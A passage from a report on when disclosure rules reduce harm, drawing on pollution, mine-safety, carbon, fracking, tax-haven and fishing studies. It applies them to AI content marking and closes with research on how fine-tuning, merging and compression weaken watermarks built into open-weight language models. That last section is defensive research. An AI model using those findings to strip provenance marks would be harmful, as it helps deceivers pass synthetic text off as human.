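Home buyers did not clearly react either. Bui describes earlier work with Mayer that followed repeat sales of houses in Massachusetts and found that reported releases had no significant effect on local prices. But the economist Sanders found that data added to the inventory later did lead households to revise their beliefs about local pollution. The two results may be compatible, because people who already know they live beside a dirty factory will change their minds only if the figures surprise them.

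The inventory's format made such surprises less likely, because ordinary readers could do little with a huge table of chemicals and weights. Some state governments passed on the raw figures for local plants, while others turned them into reports and analyses. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp (2008) found in *Information Disclosure Policy* that distributing the raw data reduced the pounds of chemicals released but had little effect on health risks, whereas processing the data reduced the risks significantly.

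A plant can cut the pounds of chemicals it releases without much reducing the risk. Suppose it releases 100,000 pounds of a mild irritant and 100 pounds of a potent carcinogen, and the carcinogen does nearly all the harm. If its neighbours see only the total, the plant can report a 10 per cent improvement by cutting the irritant alone. An analyst who weights each chemical by its toxicity would see that the harm had barely changed.

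Plants also differed in how they responded. *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure* (Doshi, Dowell and Toffel, 2011) used an expansion of the chemical list to see which plants improved most after they had to report the added substances. Two of the three researchers summarised the final results in The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory*. Plants close to their company's headquarters or to its other plants improved more than isolated ones, perhaps because they could call on expert help and because the company cared more about its local reputation. Large plants improved less than small ones where few other plants were nearby, but not where there were many, which may be because a dominant local employer can ignore its neighbours. Privately held firms improved more than listed ones, which counts against the theory that shareholders drive the improvement.

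### Old information in a more visible place

Later studies have a comparison group, which the early work on the inventory lacked. Researchers measure the change in firms that a new rule covers and subtract the change over the same period in similar firms that it doesn't cover. This removes the effect of a recession or a new technology that affects both groups equally.

A section of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law, gave researchers an unusual test because it made almost no new information public. Mine operators already had to report safety information to a federal agency, which posted it online. The law made listed companies repeat their mines' injuries and safety citations in their quarterly and annual financial reports. They also had to file a separate report whenever they received an "imminent danger order" for an especially serious hazard.

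Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett compared mines owned by companies under this rule with mines whose owners were exempt. Safety citations fell by about 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, but productivity also fell by 0.9 per cent relative to the exempt mines.

The same researchers found that mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much when a company disclosed a danger order in a financial filing as when the order appeared only on the agency's website. The typical share-price reaction to a citation was also 1.4 percentage points worse. Investors evidently read financial filings and seldom searched a mine-safety database, so the rule mostly raised q, the chance that someone with influence would notice.

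British carbon reporting had a similar starting point. Large industrial sites in Europe already reported their greenhouse gas emissions to a public EU register, but finding a company's total meant working out which sites it owned and adding up their emissions. From late 2013, listed companies incorporated in the UK had to put their total emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with 104 listed companies elsewhere in Europe between 2009 and 2018. The UK companies cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to the others, with no significant change in their profit margins.

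The 8 per cent figure is more credible than most such figures because it comes from the EU register, where accredited outsiders verify the data, and emissions were measured the same way before and after the rule. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimated a fall of about 16 per cent from the same law. Downar and colleagues say that study relied on companies' voluntary disclosures and on estimates by private data firms. The samples also differ, but a company can more easily make its emissions look low in a voluntary questionnaire than in a verified register.

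Even verified emissions can fall without much benefit to the climate. When a factory shuts down its own generator and buys electricity instead, its direct emissions fall but those of a power station elsewhere rise. Downar and colleagues measured only direct emissions, and only at European sites, so they could have counted some displaced emissions as reductions. The treated group had only 24 companies, so a few unusual firms could also have affected the result.

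It is less clear who put pressure on the British companies. Customers, employees and investors may all have preferred lower emissions. But boards also have to approve the annual report, and directors can be fined for failing to take reasonable steps to comply. Some directors may have seen their company's total for the first time and asked why it was so high. This kind of learning inside the firm cannot be separated from outside pressure in the emissions data. Companies with many sites, sectors and foreign operations improved less, which fits either explanation, since such companies are harder for their own managers to change.

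### Pressure from the neighbours

Fracking provides better evidence about outside pressure. It uses high-pressure fluid to crack rock deep underground and release oil or gas, and it brings large amounts of salty, toxic wastewater to the surface. From about 2010, US states began requiring operators to disclose each new well's location and operator, and the chemicals they had pumped into it.

Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, studied 154,324 wells in 16 states and more than 325,000 measurements of river and lake water, looking for four salts that are unusually concentrated in fracking wastewater. Because states introduced their disclosure rules at different times, the researchers could compare areas with fracking to nearby areas without it, before and after each rule. Salt concentrations fell by 9 to 14 per cent, although the result for bromide was generally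 too uncertain to count.

Several checks make it less likely that something else cleaned the water. Salt levels did not fall significantly where there was only conventional drilling, which the rules did not cover. Measures of water quality unrelated to fracking did not improve either. The timing also fits. Salt levels usually rise sharply between 91 and 180 days after drilling starts, when a new well produces most of its wastewater, and this spike shrank by 22 per cent under the disclosure rules. Operators had fewer spills. They also drilled slightly fewer wells, but production from the wells they drilled stayed the same. Most of the gain therefore came from handling waste more carefully.

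Soon after the rules took effect, local newspapers wrote more about fracking's environmental effects, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers and protests became more common. The water improved most where these things happened, and in counties that already had a local newspaper or environmental group. Counties with an active press may differ in other ways, such as wealth or the strictness of local officials, so this part of the evidence is weaker than the overall fall in salt. Still, it is hard to explain the whole pattern by operators learning from their own paperwork, since they already knew where their wells were and what they had put in them.

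Improvements were also larger where listed companies owned more of the wells, the reverse of what Doshi and colleagues found for toxic releases. Perhaps protesters and journalists find a well-known company an easier target, while the neighbours of an ordinary factory care little about who owns its shares. Ownership alone is therefore a poor predictor of which firms will respond.

One encouraging implication of the fracking result for AI is that a rule may not need to link each harm to its source, provided that most of the possible sources are on a public list. Several operators may drill in the same area, so people usually cannot trace a polluted stream to one of them. Disclosure still worked because people could put pressure on every operator they could name.

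Indonesia made information about pollution easier for the public to understand by publishing grades instead of data. Its PROPER programme, which began in 1995, gave each factory a colour, from gold for the best performers to black for the worst. In *Public disclosure of industrial pollution*, García, Sterner and Afsah compared participating factories with a control group and estimated that the programme cut two standard measures of water pollution by about 32 per cent. Both measures are based on how much oxygen the waste uses up. Factories responded at once and kept improving over the following months, and those with poor compliance records responded most. Factories with a black rating have more to gain from moving up a grade than those already rated well.

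The 32 per cent refers to the concentration of pollution in the wastewater, which a factory can reduce by adding clean water without releasing less waste. Factories with very bad readings in one period also tend to have better ones in the next by chance alone, so the control group has to include factories that started out equally bad.

Self-reported readings are most misleading when factories begin to understate them more just as publication begins, which is also when they have a new reason to lie. If a factory always reports 80 for every true 100, its reports are too low, but a 32 per cent fall in them still means a 32 per cent fall in pollution. If it starts reporting only 70 for every true 100 once the figures affect a public grade, the same fall in reports means that pollution fell by just 22 per cent.

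### Learning without an audience

Disclosure can work even when customers have almost no leverage, as it did with drinking water. Since the late 1990s, US water suppliers have had to tell their customers every year about any violations of federal standards. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to every customer, reduced their total violations by 30 to 44 per cent and the more severe health violations by 40 to 57 per cent.

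The same two researchers and a colleague repeated the work nationally in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023). They used records from 46,900 suppliers and relied on the fact that disclosure requirements vary with the number of customers. Suppliers with up to 500 customers only have to provide a report on request. Those with more have to publish it, for example in a local newspaper. Those with at least 10,000 have to mail it, and those with at least 100,000 also have to put it online.

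The researchers matched each supplier that had to publish with a similar one that didn't. After the rule took effect, health violations fell by 0.023 per supplier per year in the publishing group and rose by about 0.016 in the other, a difference of 0.039. The rule therefore prevented roughly one violation a year for every 26 suppliers, a reduction of about a third from the publishing group's average of 0.119 violations per supplier per year. The reduction lasted for at least the four years the data covered.

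Mailing the reports or posting them online had no consistent extra effect, although a report in everyone's letterbox should have done more than a newspaper notice if angry customers were responsible. The effect also did not vary reliably with customers' income, race or politics. Customers cannot take much of their business elsewhere, because nearly every supplier is a local monopoly and people drink only a small part of the water they buy. Baker and colleagues therefore think operators most likely learned to run their systems better. The suppliers already knew about their violations, having reported them to the authorities for years, but managers may have given them more attention once they had to explain each one to the public in writing.

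Baker and colleagues reached this explanation partly by elimination, and they had no data on what happened inside the suppliers. When they left out suppliers with more than 10,000 customers, they could no longer detect an effect in their preferred model, so small suppliers may have responded little or not at all. Suppliers may also have sampled their water strategically to keep violations from showing up, as earlier research in Massachusetts had found, but Baker and colleagues could not test for this nationally. Suppliers could have killed more bacteria by adding more chlorine, which creates by-products that may cause cancer, but the study found no rise in violations for those by-products.

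### Which AI actors meet the conditions

The clearest successes share several features. The law named organisations that could not easily disappear, such as a water supplier or the operator of a well. These organisations reported in a standard form, and outsiders could check at least part of the result, as water monitors did for fracking and verifiers did for carbon. Investors, protesters or the firm's own directors were paying attention. The organisation could also improve at a bearable cost, by handling wastewater more carefully or spending a little more on mine safety. Downar and colleagues cite a similar list by Hombach and Sellhorn, who add that managers need the freedom and the motivation to improve.

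These conditions come mostly from rules that worked, and researchers may be less likely to write about rules that did nothing. The weaker results for the Toxics Release Inventory are therefore useful, because they suggest that naming a firm and publishing an annual figure is not enough if the figure is hard to interpret or readers have no leverage. There is no comparable record for AI yet, since the EU's marking duty took effect only in August 2026.

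| | Large AI developer | Small developer of fine-tuned models | Anonymous user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable over time | Yes | Often only by an account name | No |
| Comparable figure | Feasible for marking, difficult for incidents | Feasible for marking | None |
| Outside check | Yes for marking, limited for incidents | Yes, by downloading the model | Rarely possible |
| Audience with leverage | Customers, investors, press and governments | Mainly the hosting site | None |
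| Able to improve | Yes, except for copies already downloaded | Before release | Yes, by using software that adds a mark |

A large developer that runs its own service is in much the same position as a listed mining company. An outsider can generate 1,000 pictures with the service, count how many carry a detectable mark and publish the result next to the scores of the developer's competitors. Rijsbosch and colleagues did this on a small scale when they tested 50 image generators. A company that scored badly would have customers to reassure and could fix the problem in its own software.

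Incident reports are harder to compare. Suppose one company reports 40 serious incidents among 400 million users, and another reports five among 10 million. The first has eight times as many incidents but a fifth of the rate. It may also have found more because it looked harder, and a public ranking by number of incidents would then penalise it for that effort. As with pounds of chemicals, somebody would have to adjust the figures for scale and severity before readers could compare the companies fairly.

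When a large developer reports a bad figure for an openly released model, it cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded. Publicity about misuse of those copies may embarrass the developer, and publishing the figure could still influence its next release. The developer could, for example, report how often a watermark built into the weights remains detectable after someone compresses the model or trains it further. Open release makes this figure easier to verify, because anybody can download the model and repeat the test.

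Publicity puts less pressure on small developers who fine-tune models, or train existing models further for a particular purpose. Many are known only by an account name on a hosting site, and they may have no paying customers. Publicity could even help developers whose models leave no mark, because a notice that warns a newspaper's picture editor about such a model could also attract people who want to use it to deceive others. The hosting site has more influence, since it can decide how prominently to display a model and what information to require before listing it. The drinking-water results suggest that some small developers who want to improve may also lack the staff or equipment to do so.

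An anonymous user has no reputation to lose, so L is close to zero however many people read about the deception. Information could still change the behaviour of a user who loses a watermark by accident. A program that compresses models could check for the watermark afterwards and display a warning if it had disappeared, much as a plant manager might learn of a leaking valve from a measurement. Some users would then keep the watermark or choose another method, but the warning would make no difference to someone who wanted to remove it.

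## What happens when some firms leave or hide from a disclosure rule

A firm can avoid a disclosure rule without filing a false report by moving to a market the rule doesn't cover, shrinking to just below the size at which the rule applies, or keeping its activity where the regulator cannot see it. Researchers have studied each of these responses in finance, pollution control or fishing. Open-weight models give AI users similar ways to avoid disclosure rules, so these studies help show how much avoidance can occur before a rule stops working.

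### Leaving for a less regulated market

The OTC Bulletin Board was a US quotation service for small companies whose shares traded through dealers rather than on a stock exchange. Until 1999, a company could appear on it without filing financial reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An eligibility rule then required every company on the board to file current reports with the SEC or with its banking or insurance regulator. According to the SEC's *OTC Bulletin Board (OTCBB) Eligibility Rule* (2004), the rule took effect in stages over the 12 months ending in June 2000. Companies that did not file lost their place on the board, but dealers could still quote their shares elsewhere, such as in the less regulated Pink Sheets.

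Most of the companies that had not been filing left the OTC Bulletin Board. Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, found that the cost of reporting forced smaller companies off. Shares of the companies that began filing to stay became more liquid, meaning investors could trade them more easily without moving the price.

Companies that were already filing also gained, although the rule did not change their obligations. Their shares earned positive returns and became permanently more liquid. Bushee and Leuz interpret this as a spillover benefit from other companies' disclosure. One plausible reason is that once the companies that would not file had left, every company on the board published accounts, so investors no longer had to check which ones did.

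These firms moved to markets that work less well. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Twilight Zone* (2017) describes research finding that shares become less liquid and more prone to sudden price crashes as disclosure requirements loosen from the Bulletin Board to the Pink Sheets to the Grey Market. The same pattern could arise if weak companies end up in the least demanding market. The researchers therefore also looked at companies that changed market or filing status, and found further evidence that regulation itself makes a difference.

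Companies that already file with the SEC can also stop filing. *Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, 2008) studied 484 companies that ended their SEC registration between 1998 and 2004 while their shares continued to trade. The law allows this when a company has fewer than 300 shareholders of record. A broker that holds shares for thousands of clients counts as one shareholder of record, so a company with many investors can qualify.

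About 300 of the companies left in 2003 and 2004, soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made reporting more expensive and increased the penalties for executives. After allowing for market returns and other trends, the researchers linked the act to about ten extra departures a month. The act was meant to make company accounts more reliable, but it also led some companies to stop publishing them.

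Relative to companies of similar size, the share prices of companies that left fell by an average of 7.5 per cent on the day of the news and the day after, and by 9.9 per cent over the 11 trading days around it. Part of this fall probably reflects bad news about the companies themselves rather than damage from the loss of reporting. A company that stops filing may be signalling that it doesn't expect to grow or raise money soon, and the companies that left were smaller and in more financial trouble than eligible companies that stayed.

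Some companies seem to have left because their managers wanted less scrutiny, rather than to save money. Companies were more likely to leave if they had few independent directors, or more spare cash than opportunities to invest it. Only 44 of the 484 companies posted their accounts on a website after leaving, although doing so costs little. Share prices also fell less for banks, which still had to report to their own regulators.

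Trading declined after companies left, even for those already in the Pink Sheets, so a change of market cannot be the whole reason. The decline was smaller for banks and for companies that voluntarily posted their accounts. Most of the companies carried on, and 417 were still trading in mid-2005. But they had become harder to hold to account. Leuz and colleagues found only eight lawsuits filed against them after they left, and only one alleged fraud committed after the departure. The researchers note that the lack of reliable information may have kept the number of lawsuits down.

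### Staying below the threshold

The Toxics Release Inventory requires a plant to report a chemical only if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. These thresholds are based on how much the plant handles, but the published figures show how much it releases. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a cleaning solvent and releases 2,000. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds and releases the same proportion, its releases fall by about 114 pounds. But the plant no longer has to report, so the published total falls by 2,000 pounds.

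Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated the size of this error in Massachusetts, where plants also have to report how much of each chemical they use. The state invites plants that stop reporting a chemical to explain why on the form. Plants stopped reporting a chemical 3,758 times between 1990 and 1999, and gave a reason for 1,271 of them. In two-thirds of the explained cases, the plant was still using the chemical, but below the threshold. The plant reported that it hadn't used the chemical that year in only 8 per cent of the explained cases.

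Nobody had recorded what plants released below the threshold, so the error can only be bounded. The whole reported decline in pollution was real if these plants released nothing, but up to 40 per cent of it came from missing reports if they went on releasing as much as in their last report. Bennear also found that a ranking of plants by releases could put them in the wrong quarter of the list up to 45 per cent of the time. Both figures are worst cases, since a plant that uses less of a chemical will probably release somewhat less of it. Some plants may also have fallen below the threshold unintentionally, for example because they lost orders.

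Other evidence suggests that firms do aim to stay below thresholds. Under the US Clean Air Act, a plant usually becomes a "major source", with stricter standards, if it has the potential to emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year. *Size-Based Environmental Regulation* (Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker, 2025) examined permit data for more than 46,000 facilities and found many clustered just below the limit. The paper's preliminary model implies that accepting major status becomes worthwhile only when a plant has the potential to emit about 124 tons. Major sources also scored about half a standard deviation higher on an enforcement index of inspections, violations and penalties.

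The Clean Air Act does much more than require disclosure, so firms have more reason to avoid its threshold than a reporting threshold. Its threshold is also based on potential pollution, so a plant that shrinks to get below it may do some good. Getting below a threshold less closely tied to harm may do no good. For example, if a model register covered only models above a certain size, a developer could stay off it with a slightly smaller model that was just as easy to misuse.

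### Moving money out of reach

French banks automatically reported their customers' investment income to the tax office, but Swiss banks did not. In April 2009, the G20 group of large economies threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to share bank information. The havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year.

In *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, Johannesen and Zucman (2014) tested the effect using restricted data on deposits in 13 havens, broken down by the depositors' home countries. A treaty between France and Switzerland, for example, would reduce French residents' Swiss deposits by about 11 per cent, and their deposits would then rise in havens that had no treaty with France. Two years after the crackdown began, the havens together held as much foreign money as before, but some of it had shifted from havens that had signed many treaties to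 those that had signed few.

In one case, soon after France and Switzerland amended their treaty, secret recordings captured a very wealthy French woman and her adviser discussing $160 million in two undeclared Swiss accounts. The adviser thought it too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or to bring it home. He proposed moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France. The money returned to France only after the recordings became public.

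The treaties were weak even where they applied, because a tax office could request information only about a named taxpayer it already had well-documented grounds to suspect. The US made only 894 requests under its more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010, although one Swiss bank admitted in 2008 to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. For most account holders, the treaties barely raised p in the reporting condition r ≤ pF, which may be why so many left their money where it was.

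The 11 per cent figure may understate how strongly tax evaders reacted. The deposits include cash that multinational companies held for other reasons, and some evaders owned their accounts through shell companies in places such as Panama, which hid their nationality from the statistics. But Johannesen and Zucman also had separate data on the Swiss account income that Europeans voluntarily declared, and found no sign that the treaties had increased it.

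A US campaign that began in 2008 produced far more disclosures. American authorities pressed Swiss banks for their clients' names and offered reduced penalties to people who came forward. In a 2020 article, Johannesen and four colleagues used US tax records to estimate that enforcement led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth around $100 billion. Most began reporting their accounts without joining the official disclosure programmes or admitting to past evasion. Since these people did not apply for the reduced penalties, fear of discovery probably motivated them more than leniency did.

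The US succeeded by pressuring banks that held the records and had American business to protect. The G20 had also pressured intermediaries, in its case the tax havens themselves, but it let each haven choose its treaty partners. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, and those treaties did nothing to help the countries losing tax revenue.

### Counting ships that broadcast no position

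Johannesen and Zucman could track the money because banks report total deposits even when they keep customers' names secret. Researchers studying fishing had no such total and had to construct one themselves. Many ships carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position, and conservation groups use the signals to monitor fishing. But a crew can switch the transponder off, and many fishing vessels don't carry one.

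For a 2024 article in *Nature*, Fernando Paolo and colleagues searched satellite images from 2017 to 2021 for ships. They relied heavily on radar, which works at night and through cloud, and checked whether each ship matched a transponder signal from the same place and time. About three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data, compared with roughly a quarter of transport and energy vessels. Much of the untracked fishing took place around South Asia, Southeast Asia and Africa, so a map based only on transponders would have shown much less fishing there than actually took place.

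These vessels may have been fishing legally. Countries differ in which boats must carry transponders, and some governments track their fleets without publishing the data. Radar misses many small boats and cannot identify a ship's owner. A coastguard can use radar to decide where to send a patrol, but someone still has to find the vessel and establish whether it broke a rule.

The method works because a steel hull reflects radar whether or not the crew cooperates. Researchers can count all the larger ships and subtract those that broadcast to find how many are silent. Synthetic pictures have no equally dependable signal. Counting the marked pictures on a platform would show how many came from compliant tools, but the number of unmarked synthetic ones could only be roughly estimated. A regulator might do better with a random sample of confirmed frauds. Investigators could try to establish which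 tool each fraudster used, and so estimate how much of the harm came from services that mark their output.

### When displacement cancels the gain

That share is one of four numbers needed to work out whether a rule still reduces harm when some actors leave. The formula below is only an illustration, because nobody has measured all four for an AI rule.

- **s** is the share of total harm that comes from actors the rule covers.
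- **e** is the proportion by which those who stay reduce their harm.
- **d** is the share of covered activity that leaves, weighted by the harm it was doing.
- **k** is the harm this activity does after leaving, relative to before.

If covered actors originally did one unit of harm, those who stay now do (1 − d)(1 − e) and those who leave do dk. Subtracting both from one and multiplying by s gives the fall in total harm:

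s[e(1 − d) − d(k − 1)].

The term e(1 − d) is the reduction in harm from those who stay, and d(k − 1) is the extra harm from those who leave. Suppose that covered actors cause 70 per cent of the harm, those who stay reduce their harm by 20 per cent, and 10 per cent of the covered activity leaves. Total harm falls by 12.6 per cent if the activity that leaves is as harmful as before (k = 1), and by 9.1 per cent if it becomes 50 per cent more harmful (k = 1.5).

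The rule breaks even when e(1 − d) = d(k − 1), or

k = 1 + e(1 − d)/d.

In this example, the activity that leaves would have to become 2.8 times as harmful to cancel the benefit. The break-even point does not depend on s. A rule that covers a small part of the problem has a small effect, but it can still be positive.

| Change in total harm when s = 0.7 and e = 0.2 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 3 |
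|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of covered activity leaves | −16.1% | −12.6% | −9.1% | +1.4% |
| 30% of covered activity leaves | −20.3% | −9.8% | +0.7% | +32.2% |

When k is below 1, departures reduce harm. For instance, a dishonest company that moves to the Pink Sheets may find fewer people willing to buy its shares. The bank treaties are closer to the case where k is 1 and e is almost zero. Under them, money moved but hardly anyone became more honest, and the total stayed about the same.

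For AI, k could be above or below 1. Someone who moves from a company's website to a model on a private computer escapes the company's filters and logs as well as its mark, and so may do more damage. But a casual user may find the local software awkward and make fewer pictures.

Counting the firms that leave can give a misleading value for d. If the 10 per cent of firms that leave caused 40 per cent of the covered harm, d is 0.4. With k at 1.5 and the other numbers as before, total harm rises by 5.6 per cent, even though nine firms in ten stayed and improved. In Minnesota, by contrast, the missing toxic-release reports came mostly from minor polluters and barely affected the totals.

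A regulator that raises e also risks raising d. Suppose a stricter version of the rule makes those who stay improve by 30 per cent instead of 20, but drives out 25 per cent of the activity instead of 10. If k is 1.5, total harm falls by 7 per cent instead of 9.1. The surge of departures after Sarbanes-Oxley suggests this trade-off is real, although the share-price data do not show whether those departures outweighed the act's benefits.

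The formula also leaves out the benefit to companies that had always filed reports, which gained when the Bulletin Board lost its non-filers. It doesn't account for the possibility that a growing unregulated market attracts actors the rule never covered.

### When a visible split helps

Knowing which firms refuse to comply with a disclosure rule can help an inspector find the dangerous ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms are dangerous. Of the 1,000, 900 comply, including 20 of the dangerous firms, and 100 refuse, including the other 80. An inspector with time for 100 visits would find about ten dangerous firms by choosing at random from all 1,000, but 80 by visiting every firm that refused.

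Now suppose that the 100 firms also disappear from every official list. The inspector can choose only among the 900 that complied, and finds about two dangerous firms in 100 visits. The same firms have defected in both cases, but in the second the rule leads the inspector to the safest ones. Companies that go dark resemble the first case more closely, because they file a public form to deregister and their shares still have a name and a price. Untracked fishing vessels resembled the second until researchers looked for them with radar.

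Investors can also use a visible split between firms that disclose more and firms that disclose less. In 2007, the company that ran the Pink Sheets began sorting the companies quoted there into tiers by how much information they made available. *Private Intermediary Innovation and Market Liquidity* examined how trading changed after the tiers appeared. Around a key date before the tiers were released, share returns tended to be higher for companies whose liquidity later improved, which suggests that some investors foresaw the improvement. The tiers were useful because the people who risked losing money could see them before buying, and could offer a lower price or decide not to buy.

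Cutting off noncompliant companies is riskier than labelling them. When the SEC tightened the rules on quoting companies that did not publish current information, Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. 'pink sheets' in shakeup* reported in September 2021 that brokers expected those shares to become very hard to trade. Customers could still sell, but probably at a poor price, so the loss would fall partly on people who had bought the shares before the change. Some of the companies also had legitimate reasons for not publishing accounts.

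A split helps much less when the people who can see it are not the people who get hurt. A tax evader may know which havens share information, but the other taxpayers, who have to make up the lost revenue, cannot avoid the havens that don't. Similarly, a newspaper choosing an image generator could check whether it marks its pictures and reject one that doesn't, but a person who receives a forged photograph never sees that choice. The split helps that person only if a missing mark is itself a warning, which depends on how much honest content is also unmarked.

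## How well watermarks survive in open-weight models

Most text watermarks, including Google's SynthID, are added by the software that chooses each token (a word or word fragment) based on the model's scores. People who run an open-weight model with software that doesn't add one get text without a watermark.

Developers of open-weight models therefore need a watermark that is part of the weights and survives the changes people normally make to them.

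### Counting favoured tokens

One main family of text watermarks began with *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Before drawing each token, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to select a fraction γ of the vocabulary to favour, then adds a constant to the score of every favoured token. Adding 2 multiplies the odds of drawing a favoured token by about 7.4, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 88 per cent.

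The effect is much smaller when the next word is predictable. If a model assigns 99 per cent probability to a word outside the favoured set, the same adjustment raises the total probability of the favoured tokens from 1 per cent to only 7 per cent. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which "Obama" almost always follows. Computer code and familiar quotations are similarly predictable, so their watermarks are weak.

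The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. If g of the T tokens are favoured, the test score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The term γT is the number of favoured tokens expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. If half the vocabulary is favoured, a 200-token text would contain an average of 100 favoured tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.07. A text with 130 favoured tokens has a z of 4.24, which about one in 90,000 unwatermarked texts reaches. A text with 110 has a z of 1.41, which about 8 per cent of unwatermarked texts reach. A detector with a 1 per cent false-positive rate, meaning it wrongly flags one unwatermarked text in 100, requires a z of at least 2.33, so it flags the first text but not the second.

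The formula assumes that the count follows a bell curve, which is a good approximation only for long texts. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) also sets out tests that use the exact distribution. Repetition can inflate the count too. If "Obama" happens to be a favoured token after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name 20 times gains 20 favoured tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues avoid this by counting each repeated phrase only once.

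In a test on a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, watermarked texts of about 200 tokens contained an average of 159.5 favoured tokens. The detector caught 98.4 per cent of these texts, even with a strict threshold of 4. Most of the texts it missed were highly predictable.

The same arithmetic applies when a watermark is weakened but not removed. Suppose that altering a model reduces the share of favoured tokens in its output from 65 per cent to 55. A typical 200-token text then has 110 favoured tokens instead of 130, and the detector misses it. But an 800-token text would have about 440, for a z of 2.83, and the detector would still flag it. A weakened watermark may therefore still be useful for long reports, but not for social media posts.

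### Moving the watermark into the weights

A developer can build a watermark into a model through distillation, which trains one copy of the model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The teacher runs with watermarking software that makes it more likely to choose the favoured tokens. The student trains until it favours the same tokens without the software. The developer then releases the student, which should produce watermarked text in any ordinary program that runs it.

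The student doesn't learn the pattern perfectly, because the key makes the favoured tokens look random. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents OpenMark, a method that trains the pattern and the model together to make the pattern learnable. The detector then looks for the learned pattern rather than the original.

Developers can also watermark a model by editing its weights directly. GaussMark adds small random numbers, generated from a secret key, to one part of the model. This slightly changes which texts the model is likely to produce, and the detector measures how well a text fits that change. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) starts from GaussMark and trains the model further, rewarding it for texts that the detector scores highly and penalising it for moving away from good human writing. On a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised the detection rate from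 78.8 to 96.4 per cent at a 1 per cent false-positive rate and slightly improved text quality.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) adds a watermark by changing only the model's last layer, which produces the token scores. The altered layer favours different tokens depending on the meaning of the preceding text. Passages with similar meanings get similar favoured tokens, which helps the watermark survive rewording.

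A watermark in a model's weights can make its writing slightly worse. Perplexity, one measure of quality, is how poorly another model predicts the text; lower is usually better. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, July 2026), distillation raised the perplexity of a model's English text from 3.8 to between 5.4 and 5.7. Its scores on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most two or three percentage points. A developer who competes on quality may notice even a loss that small.

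### Ordinary changes to a model

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) ran the first systematic test of watermark durability in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*. They put five watermarks, four from earlier work and one variant of their own, into Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. They then altered each watermarked model in ways common on Hugging Face and had it continue 100 news articles for 200 tokens each. Their detector allowed a fairly lenient 5 per cent false-positive rate.

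Compressing a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16, did little damage to the watermark. The distilled version of the Kirchenbauer watermark was detectable in 99 per cent of texts before compression and at least 98 per cent afterwards. Setting half of the weights to zero, another way to shrink a model, also made little difference. Both techniques are designed to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the watermark.

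Merging weakened the watermark more. People merge models by blending their weights, for example to combine one that is good at German with one that is good at mathematics. If a watermark raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.54, an equal blend with the original model would bring it back to 0.52, halving the change. After an equal blend, Gloaguen and colleagues detected the distilled watermark in 50 per cent of texts. When the original made up about 70 per cent of the blend, they detected it in only 17 per cent.

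Fine-tuning on general web text weakened the watermarks even more. After 2,500 training steps that could change every weight, detection rates for the five watermarks ranged from 10 to 29 per cent. At the threshold used, detectors also flag 5 per cent of texts that have no watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that no existing method was durable enough.

Many hobbyists use a lighter form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. After 2,500 steps of LoRA on web text, the distilled watermark was still detectable in 52 per cent of texts. When the training material was mathematics problems, the figure was 99 per cent.

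The researchers measured that last figure on news text, and the watermark weakened much more in mathematical text. Bakshi and colleagues found the same pattern after training Llama-2-7B to follow instructions. Their detector found the OpenStamp watermark in every news text but in only 69.9 per cent of the answers to instructions. It found a distilled watermark in 95.2 per cent of news texts and 9.0 per cent of answers. A watermark therefore weakens most in the kind of text the user trained the model to write, which is usually the kind they will publish.

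Watermarks seem to survive fine-tuning better when the model has been trained on more watermarked text. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a watermark into a small model based on GPT-2, using either the usual 40 million tokens or about 9 billion. They then fine-tuned both versions on mathematics for 2,500 steps. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the detection rate was 48 per cent for the version trained on 40 million tokens and 81 per cent for the version trained on 9 billion. It was 91 per cent for a model trained only on watermarked text from the start. But these gains took more than 200 times as much training data, and fine-tuning on web text still reduced detection to about 60 per cent.

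### Methods designed for durability

Later methods produce watermarks that are strong at first and weaken less when people alter the model. The table shows the share of texts each method detects at a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

| Method and model | Unaltered | 8-bit compression | Equal merge | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
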